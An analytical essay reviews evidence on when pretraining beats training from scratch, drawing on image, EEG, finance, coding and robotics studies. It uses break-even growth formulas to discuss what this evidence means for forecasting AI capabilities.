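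*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found that pretraining on ImageNet gave better accuracy on wildlife photographs than pretraining on Snapshot Serengeti, even though Snapshot Serengeti is much closer to the test photographs in style and content. Adding it to ImageNet only shortened fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Snapshot Serengeti is less varied, since a fixed camera keeps photographing the same scene.

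In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) found something similar with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed 153 related classes from the ImageNet pretraining data, and most of the benefit remained. TabPFN is a more extreme example because it is pretrained on artificial tables that describe nothing real.

Pretraining data can differ a good deal from the task in subject matter and still help. A mismatch in what the network has to learn seems more damaging. Pretraining on the same ImageNet photographs hurt some detectors when the network learned to name the class, but helped them when it learned to fill in missing regions.

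### The strength of the rival

Zoph and colleagues' augmentation experiment is the cleanest test of the rival's strength, since stronger augmentation alone turned pretraining's small lead into a deficit.

A rival model can also benefit from built-in structure, an architecture that guarantees some property of the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether a railway network is fully connected. The order of the stations in the list shouldn't matter, and a graph neural network gives the same answer for every order by design. Ten stations can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and an ordinary language model isn't guaranteed to give the same answer for all of them.

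*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the graph, the task and the language model fixed and changed only how the text described the graph. Accuracy changed by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. A specialist model with the right structure doesn't need training examples to learn to ignore such differences.

A strong alternative to pretraining does not always erase its advantage. In translation, systems without pretraining once beat T5 by using back-translation. Pretrained models now lead, though they are also much larger.

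### What pretraining supplies

Pretraining might give a model a good starting point, general skills such as grammar, or specific facts. A team can get a good starting point from the task's own text, as Krishna and colleagues did with self-pretraining. Facts are harder to replace because the task data may not contain them.

Competition problems come closest to isolating the effect of the starting point, because briefly pretraining on general web text closed at least a quarter of the gap to full pretraining in most of Hassid and colleagues' configurations. Even the models they trained from scratch used Qwen's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and they note that the way it was built could carry over some prior knowledge.

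Image and sentiment classifiers fit this explanation less well. Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, measured which combinations of inputs a network relies on. For the phrase "green thumb", meaning a talent for gardening, the measure is

interaction = v(green, thumb) − v(green) − v(thumb) + v(neither)

where v is the network's log-odds for the correct class when it sees only those words. A large value means that the pair matters beyond what each word contributes alone.

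Fine-tuned networks discarded more than twice as much of this pretrained knowledge as they kept. Networks trained from scratch, however, learned only 13% to 45% of what the fine-tuned ones kept, so pretraining seems to have supplied some lasting knowledge as well as a convenient starting point. But Jiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small task datasets, so more data might reduce it. A network trained from scratch could also reach the right answer through different combinations.

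### Model size

The Python experiments best isolate the effect of model size. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger models got more transfer from text, and that only small models performed worse with pretraining than without it.

Competition problems are an exception. As the models grew, the edge from full pretraining rose and then fell in mathematics and shrank in programming.

Studies of brain recordings disagree about whether larger pretrained models perform better. In *OmniEEG-Bench*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that larger models tended to rank higher across 58 datasets, but *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* found no consistent benefit from size. Lu and colleagues kept the pretrained weights frozen and trained only a simple output layer. Larger models might start with better features but lose that advantage when researchers fine-tune all the weights on few labels.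 Both studies compared models that also differ in ways other than size, so neither isolates the effect of size.

### How the model is adapted

Vasconcelos and colleagues' detectors show the effect of adaptation most clearly, since pretraining on more photographs helped only when they froze the backbone.

One EEG result is harder to attribute to the training settings. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained model called LUNA on one dataset and trained the same architecture from random weights, using the same three learning rates for both. The pretrained model's AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, while the randomly initialized model scored about 0.95 at every rate. The pretrained model did best at the highest rate, so an even higher one might have narrowed the gap. This is one of thirty pairings of model and dataset in the paper, and it doesn't overturn the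 average gain in the larger benchmark. But it shows that pretrained weights can be a worse starting point than random ones even when task data is not plentiful.

### The limit with unlimited data

With unlimited data and the best possible training, a general model cannot beat the best single-task model, as McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*. They score predictions with a rule, such as log loss, under which a model does best on average only by reporting the true probability of each possible answer. For any input and task, the ideal general model and the ideal model for that task alone both report these probabilities, so they perform equally well.

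The argument also covers models with limits on, say, their number of parameters. Let S be the set of models allowed for the single task and G the set allowed as general models. A general model used under the same limits must belong to both sets, and

lowest loss in (G ∩ S) ≥ lowest loss in S

because removing options from a set can't improve its best member. McDermott and colleagues conclude that any advantage of a general model must come from somewhere else, such as easier learning, greater efficiency or extra capacity. Their framework covers models used without fine-tuning, but the same reasoning applies to a fine-tuned model, which is itself one of the possible models for the task.

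None of this says how much data is enough. A real model's error has roughly four parts:

error = unavoidable error + limits of the architecture + too little data + imperfect training

Pretraining can't reduce the first part of the error, or the second if both copies share an architecture. It can reduce the other two, which can persist at any dataset size people actually collect. For instance, if the removable error falls as slowly as n^(−0.1), halving it takes 1,024 times as much data.

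Pretrained models can keep their edge even when there is enough data for the task, because training doesn't always make full use of it. ELECTRA, for example, learned to recognise paraphrases only after self-pretraining on the task's own text. More computing power doesn't always help, because repeating the same data brings diminishing returns.

General models used zero-shot face another obstacle, which is that the description of a task may be ambiguous. McDermott and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 7 days or within 30. If the instruction is just "predict readmission", no model can be right under both definitions about a patient who returns on day 20. They measure the cost as

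extra error = H(y | x, r) − H(y | x, t)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer y, r is the description the model receives and t is the actual task. Labelled examples can reveal which definition applies, much as they revealed the unstated annotation rules in Šuppa and Kopčan's datasets.

### What equal accuracy can hide

The limit also assumes that the test cases resemble the training cases. Even unlimited scans from one hospital might not be enough to train a model that works well on scans from another, so pretraining could keep an advantage there.

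Hendrycks and colleagues responded in 2019 to He and colleagues' finding that detectors trained from scratch could catch up with pretrained ones. They pretrained image classifiers on a low-resolution version of ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 training images. The table shows percentages.

| Measure | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained |
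|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 87.3 | 87.1 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Accuracy on adversarial images | 45.8 | 57.4 | 24.3 | 33.5 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 6.4 | 2.9 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Average error with wrong training labels | 28.7 | 15.9 | 55.4 | 39.1 |

The first two rows come from the same networks, all trained on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. Pretraining made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary images but added 9 to 12 points on adversarial ones. The pretraining had to include adversarial images too, because ordinary pretraining did not make the networks much more robust.

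Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If it is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. For the last row, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced varying shares of the training labels, from none to all, with random ones and averaged the results. Longer training had let the detectors catch up, but here it made things worse because the network memorised the wrong labels.

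They also made some classes rare, with as few as 250 images compared with 5,000 for the most common. Pretraining cut the error on less common classes from 26.0% to 8.8%. The overall error also fell, from 23.7% to 8.0%, so this was mostly a general improvement, not a case where models with equal overall accuracy differed on the less common classes.

More recent tests support parts of this account. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) pretrained image classifiers without labels and found that their lead widened as the share of wrong training labels grew. On versions of CIFAR that contain real annotators' mistakes, pretraining raised accuracy by 4% to 6%.

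In robotics, Barreiros and colleagues found that pretraining's advantage on their simpler simulated tasks was clearer under changed conditions. On the five harder kitchen tasks, the pretrained policies had a significantly higher success rate on three under the original conditions but on only one under the changed conditions, as complete successes, already rare, became rarer. The pretrained policies completed a significantly larger share of the steps on four of the five tasks under both conditions.

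For medical images, the kind of pretraining affects calibration. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that models pretrained on medical images were mostly better calibrated than others. Standard corrections, such as rescaling a model's confidence after training, did not reliably remove this difference.

Fine-tuning can also undo good calibration. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) studied models of atoms trained first on lower-accuracy data and then on higher-accuracy data. On unfamiliar cases, these models ranked their predictions by reliability better than models that skipped the first stage. But their calibration was best near the start of the second stage and then got worse, while the ranking kept improving. A team that tracks only prediction error could therefore stop training at the wrong point.

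### Whether general models have displaced specialists

Rezaee reviews 186 papers from 2016 to 2026 to examine whether language models that read data as text have replaced specialist architectures. The papers cover nine types of data, including tables, graphs, molecules and proteins. Rezaee distinguishes eight meanings of "replace", because a model might match a specialist's accuracy but need more examples, cost more to run or fail under unfamiliar conditions.

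The review finds that language models have not generally replaced other methods, but they are competitive when a table has only a few labelled rows or when a database of facts includes written descriptions. The strongest positive result comes from MoLFormer, a transformer pretrained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters, which outperformed graph neural networks on several tasks.

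Some apparent successes of pretraining did not hold up under closer testing. Rezaee describes how Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three forecasting systems and compared the results on 13 datasets. The reduced systems did better in most comparisons and needed far less computing power. Replacing the pretrained weights with random ones did not worsen the forecasts either, so text pretraining evidently contributed little to them.

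Language models have been more successful at choosing and improving specialist models. MLE-STAR, a system that uses a language model this way, earned medals in 64% of the Kaggle data-science competitions its developers tested it on. Specialist models are still needed, because they make the predictions.

However, the review's findings don't count against pretraining itself. TabPFN and the forecasting models Chronos and TiRex are all pretrained, but Rezaee counts them among the alternatives to language models because they don't process their data as ordinary text. Their success is evidence that pretraining can help without language.

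The evidence is also uneven. Rezaee relies most on twelve comparisons. Only four of them report or control the computing budget, and in four of them one side had information the other lacked. Rezaee screened the papers alone, and a check against a second rater found only moderate agreement. About 40% of the papers are preprints, and five of the nine data types rest on one to three references each. The only reference for code is a test from early 2024, which is far too old to describe current models.

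The most important missing evidence concerns scale. Rezaee looked for but found no studies that enlarged a language model and a comparable specialist together and measured the difference between them. Rezaee therefore couldn't determine whether the remaining gaps are closing as language models grow.

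## What this means for forecasts of AI capabilities

A forecast of when AI will be able to do some job depends on whether the gains come from better general models or from data and practice specific to that job. If general models adapt easily, many jobs could become automatable at about the same time, and progress in general models is the main thing to track. If each task needs its own data and practice, AI will gain abilities one at a time, starting with the tasks whose data is easiest to get.

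### One general model for many tasks

The first view, the generalist position, is partly a reaction to an older picture of AI as a collection of services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with its own goals. It could be a growing set of services, each performing some task, that together come to cover nearly everything.

Drexler's services could be "both narrow and broad", and one of them would be the development of new services. He defined services by what they do, not by how developers build them, so his claim does not require a new model to be trained for each task. He used translation as an example of a focused service that can draw on very broad knowledge, and a general model fine-tuned for translation fits that description well. Writing just before GPT-2 appeared, Drexler did not foresee that one expensive pretrained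 model could be the starting point for so many services.

The generalist position puts that model at the centre. Its argument has four steps:

1. A capable model costs so much to train that starting again for every task would be wasteful.
2. Much of what a model learns for one task, such as how to read English, is useful for others.
3. A developer can therefore pay for the shared part once and adapt the result to each task with little further data or compute.
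4. Adapted models will displace systems built separately, because a separate system has to recover its whole cost from a single task.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for timing. Suppose that building a system from scratch costs $1 billion per task, while a general model costs $50 billion once and then $50 million per task. By the formula that Buss and colleagues used for particle detectors, the general model is cheaper in total from the 53rd task onwards. With $10 billion a year to spend, the from-scratch approach automates ten tasks every year. The general approach automates none for five years and then 200 a year. After six years the totals are 60 and 200, but someone extrapolating from the first five years would have expected the general approach to automate almost nothing.

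The third step is the weakest. The earlier fine-tuning experiments mostly support it where task data already exists, but they provide little evidence about the cost of getting that data. For robots, collecting demonstrations can be the largest expense.

### Progress one task at a time

The task-data position starts from Hassid and colleagues' argument that post-training fits models to the tasks people will judge them on. Post-training can now use as much data as the entire pretraining of a leading model did four or five years ago. Hassid and colleagues call the process reactive because developers can only collect examples and build practice environments for needs they already know about.

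The second premise is that the resulting skills transfer little to other tasks, as Hassid and colleagues found with mathematics and programming. If both premises hold, the best predictor of what AI will be able to do next is the supply of data and practice environments for each task.

Andrew Ng's letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* makes a similar case from experience rather than an experiment. To improve a model on one programming language or one niche in healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, then clean, deduplicate and paraphrase that text. Teaching a model to use a web browser may take many simulated environments, each covering a narrow set of tasks. People generalise much further from far less practice. Ng still expects rapid progress to continue, through piecemeal improvements and models' limited ability to generalise.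 The task-data position is about what drives progress, so it does not imply that progress will be slow.

A generalist can reply that better pretrained models need less task-specific training data. Šuppa and Kopčan's results suggest this, since 500 labels improved a recent 27-billion-parameter model much more than they improved RoBERTa. General models can also generate training data, as they did for the mathematics and programming solutions that Hassid and colleagues used. And the lack of transfer between domains may come from training on one domain at a time, whereas commercial developers mix many.

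The strongest counterargument is that the ease with which general models adapt to new tasks is partly an illusion. A model may seem to pick up a new task from a short prompt because its developers have already spent months training it on similar tasks. On this view, the work needed for each task is still done, but during post-training, where users do not see it.

As a remedy, Hassid and colleagues propose models that learn how to learn, which brings the two positions closer together. When such a model couldn't do a task, it would gather examples, build a practice environment and retrain itself, or train a small specialist model to use as a tool. If that worked well, the supply of task data would depend on the general model's abilities, and forecasters could no longer treat the two as separate inputs. The system would also closely resemble Drexler's service of developing new services.

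### Specialists with and without a general model underneath

Whether the success of specialists counts against the generalist position depends on how developers built them. A specialist trained from random weights on one task's data is a real alternative to general models, so its success would count against the position. But the generalist position predicts success for a general model with heavy extra training, even if its developers call it a specialist.

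BloombergGPT falls in between. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model with 50 billion parameters that Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained from random weights. The training collection had 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. Wu and colleagues argued that general models could not replace specialised ones, citing smaller models for science and medicine that had beaten general models in their own fields. Most of Bloomberg's uses were financial, so the team wanted a model that was excellent at finance and still competent elsewhere.

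General models caught up with BloombergGPT within months. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models trained for each task. The table shows F1 on a 100-point scale, except for the last row, which shows accuracy. GPT-4's prompt included a few examples for every task except the last.

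| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment about a particular aspect | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step questions about company finances | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, finding names, BloombergGPT still had no advantage over general models as a group, because GPT-NeoX, an older general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61.0.

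Pretraining on financial text apparently did help BloombergGPT. On the other four tasks, it beat all three of the older general models in the comparison, one of which had 176 billion parameters. But the next generation of general models improved by more than the financial text had added. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's size may be the reason. The comparison with GPT-4 is imperfect, because the scores come from different teams and GPT-4's training data may have included some of the public test questions.

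Bloomberg's private data was also a smaller advantage than it might seem, because a general developer could have collected much of the same material. About 82% of the financial text came from the web, and Bloomberg's own articles made up 0.7% of the whole training collection. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost of training Bloomberg's model at about $2.67 million and warns that such a model goes out of date as markets change. A company that builds its own base model has to pay for training again with each update, while one that adapts somebody else's can switch to a better base.

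The small models in the last column did much better than BloombergGPT, and most of them were adapted from general pretrained models such as BERT. The exception is the name finder, a conditional random field, which is an older statistical method that labels each word partly based on its neighbours' labels. It beat GPT-4 by 26 points when trained on financial agreements similar to the test documents, but scored 17.2 when trained on a general dataset. This result clearly favours task data, although the test had only 98 samples and GPT-4 is now an old model.

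### A general model with heavy task training

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built the other way. Cursor makes software in which AI agents write and edit code. To build the model, it started from Kimi K2.5, an openly available general model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor continued the pretraining on data that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning on software tasks, using the same tools the model would have in the finished product.

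The table shows percentage scores from Cursor's own tests. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' working sessions. SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench are public benchmarks.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

The extra training added 25 points on CursorBench, 14 on Terminal-Bench and 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain was largest on the test most like the training, as expected under the task-data position. Cursor describes a close match between training and real use as its main insight. Part of the gain probably comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual almost disappears if the starting score is the 73.0 reported by Kimi's developers.

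Some evidence also supports the generalist position. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI did not build only for coding, scored higher than Composer 2 on all three tests, though Composer 2 cost less to run. Cursor also started from a general model, and an experiment in its report suggests that the quality of the base matters. Cursor gave copies of a smaller model three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards afterwards. The continued pretraining was mostly on code, so the experiment does not show that a broader base helps.

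The adaptation was expensive in absolute terms. Reinforcement learning ran on GPUs in three regions, and each attempt at a task needed its own virtual machine with a full development environment. Cursor built a system that could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines at once in a single cluster. A company without that infrastructure, or without records of how programmers work, would find the third step of the generalist argument much harder to carry out.

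Cursor has since moved towards more general models. It trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist but describes its next model, Grok 4.5, as its first built for more than software engineering. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the release in July. The training mix was broader but still included trillions of tokens of Cursor's own data on how developers and agents work. The change is weak evidence that specialists can't last, because Cursor's circumstances changed too. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, which gave Cursor access to far more computing power for training.

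### Problems with no solved examples

In 2026, AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Nobody could have trained them on solutions to those problems, so the results are a natural test of the task-data position.

What the result implies depends on what counts as the task. If the task is to prove one particular theorem, there were no examples, and a version of the position that requires them is wrong. The scores of Hassid and colleagues' models on newly written competition problems had already shown this. If the task is to prove theorems in general, there were many examples, because mathematicians have published proofs for centuries. A model can also practise without solutions where a program can check its work, and a proof checker can verify proofs of new theorems as easily as proofs of old ones.

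The proofs are harder to reconcile with the intermediate claim that models do well only on problems much like those in their training. Hassid and colleagues say that post-trained models often fail on problems very different from those they were trained on. Experts have already tried the known methods on a famous open problem and failed, so solving it should require something unusual. That might still be an unusually long combination of familiar steps, found after a great many attempts. Mathematicians can judge whether this is true of a given proof, but it is difficult to express their judgment as a distance from the training data.

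Cursor's report contains some evidence that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Throughout Composer 2's training, both its average score and the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts rose. If reinforcement learning only made a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, as critics often argue, only the average score should have risen.

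None of this shows how much broad pretraining contributed to the proofs. Measuring that would require comparing two models with the same mathematical practice, one pretrained on all kinds of text and the other on mathematics alone. A forecaster would also need to know how many open problems the systems tried and failed to solve, since published proofs show only the successes.

I think the task-data position should cover reliable ways to check answers as well as solved examples. A field with no solved examples could then advance quickly if it had a strict checker that was easy to run. Medical advice could advance more slowly despite its many written examples, because its consequences may take years to appear.

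### A forecast for one task

For a single task, the disagreement comes down to two growth rates. Suppose that 50,000 labelled examples exist today and that the number doubles every year. Suppose also that a model trained from scratch would need 1 million examples to match the best pretrained model. If D is the number of examples now, B is the break-even point now, and g and h are the factors by which each grows per year, the two meet after

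years = ln(B / D) ÷ ln(g / h)

Here B / D is 20. If the break-even point doesn't change, h is 1 and the answer is ln 20 ÷ ln 2, or 4.3 years. The table shows what happens if better general models keep raising the break-even point.

| Yearly growth of the break-even point | Years until the curves meet | Examples needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 1 million |
| 1.2 times | 5.9 | 2.9 million |
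| 1.5 times | 10.4 | 68 million |
| 1.8 times | 28.4 | 18 trillion |
| 2 times | never | – |

The forecast date at which training data reaches the break-even point is far more sensitive to growth rates than to starting values. Halving today's break-even point makes that date one year earlier if the break-even point stays fixed, and 2.4 years earlier if it grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. Raising that growth factor from 1.5 to 1.8 makes the date 18 years later.

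The last column is a check on whether the forecast makes sense. No shop will have 18 trillion labelled messages, so that row also means "never" in practice. If the supply levelled off at 10 million messages, the 1.5 row would become "never" too, because the break-even point would have passed 22 million by the time the shop had that many. The limit comes sooner for robots, since recording even a million demonstrations by hand would take about 26,000 hours.

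Real break-even points also move in jumps, when somebody releases a better pretrained model. Suppose that the point stays at 1 million for five years and then jumps to 5 million. The from-scratch model takes the lead after 4.3 years, loses it at year 5 and regains it at about 6.6. A forecast that gives a single date for the from-scratch model taking the lead would leave out the two later changes.

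Measuring h is difficult. If experimenters test data sizes that double each time, they can place a break-even point only within a factor of two. If they found it between 125,000 and 250,000 examples three years ago and between 500,000 and 1 million today, it has grown by a factor of 2 to 8 overall, or 1.26 to 2 each year. A dataset that has 50,000 examples today and doubles yearly would reach the break-even point in five years at the low end of that range, but never at the high end.

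A useful forecast for one task therefore needs quite a lot of information:

- **The comparison.** A small pretrained model may need only hundreds of labels to beat a general model used zero-shot, while a model trained from scratch may never match a fine-tuned one.
- **The break-even point on at least two dates**, with the same test and equally careful tuning on both sides. The rising row limits for TabPFN are no substitute.
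- **The growth of usable task data, and its likely ceiling.** Duplicates and wrong labels add to the count without adding much information.
- **Who else gets the data.** If the examples are public, developers of general models can train on them too, which pushes up the break-even point as the data grows.
- **The smallest difference that matters to users.** A specialist that is half a point worse may be good enough if it is much cheaper to run.
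- **The conditions of use.** A tie on familiar test cases can hide a large gap on a new hospital's scans or next year's customers.

Even if forecasters have a good estimate of which kind of model will be better, they can't infer from it when either will be good enough to do the job. In the Icelandic translation results, for example, the general models had a huge lead over a dedicated system but still fell short of the human translation.

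### If fresh pretraining text runs short

The break-even point will probably rise more slowly if pretraining stops improving, which could happen if developers run short of text. Ng writes that progress became harder once developers had used nearly all the open information on the web. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied how far developers can stretch the text they have by repeating it or having a language model paraphrase it.

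They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion reused ones. The loss followed

loss = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η × D′)^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. (B and D have different meanings here from those in the forecast.) The factor η is the value of a reused token compared with a fresh one, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. As D′ grows, η falls, so the text is never worth more than D × (1 + R) fresh tokens, the same kind of ceiling as in Sedova and colleagues' formula for repeated German text. That formula treats R as a constant, but Qin and colleagues found that it shrinks as models get larger and as the amount of fresh text per parameter increases.

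The fitted values imply that, with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, endlessly repeating the text makes it worth about 12 times its length to a model with 50 million parameters, but only 5 times to one with 600 million. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters gives about 2.5 times. If a model of that size had the 18 trillion tokens used for Qwen-2.5, repetition would add only about a fifth to the text's worth. These last two figures are rough because a 7-billion-parameter model is more than ten times larger than any in the experiment.

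Paraphrasing helped the smallest models more than repetition did, but it lost this advantage in larger models. Qin and colleagues estimate that it is ineffective for models with about 7 billion parameters or more. However, the model that wrote their paraphrases had only 1.7 billion parameters, and it just restated each document in another format. A stronger model that adds worked reasoning, or solves new problems and checks the answers, might produce more useful training data than paraphrases.

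A shortage of text would not necessarily stop the break-even point from rising. The formula has a separate term for model size, so larger models could still improve. Better training methods can also improve results from the same data, as masked pretraining did with the ImageNet photographs. The shortage also affects specialists, because a model cannot be trained from scratch on endless repeats of the same examples.

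In the worked forecast, even a partial slowdown would make the curves meet much sooner. If the break-even point grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for three years and then stopped at about 3.4 million examples, they would meet after 6.1 years instead of 10.4. But a lack of public text also gives developers of general models more reason to buy or collect private records of people doing particular jobs, as SpaceXAI did with Cursor's. A specialist's best data could then be used to train a general model that competes with the specialist.
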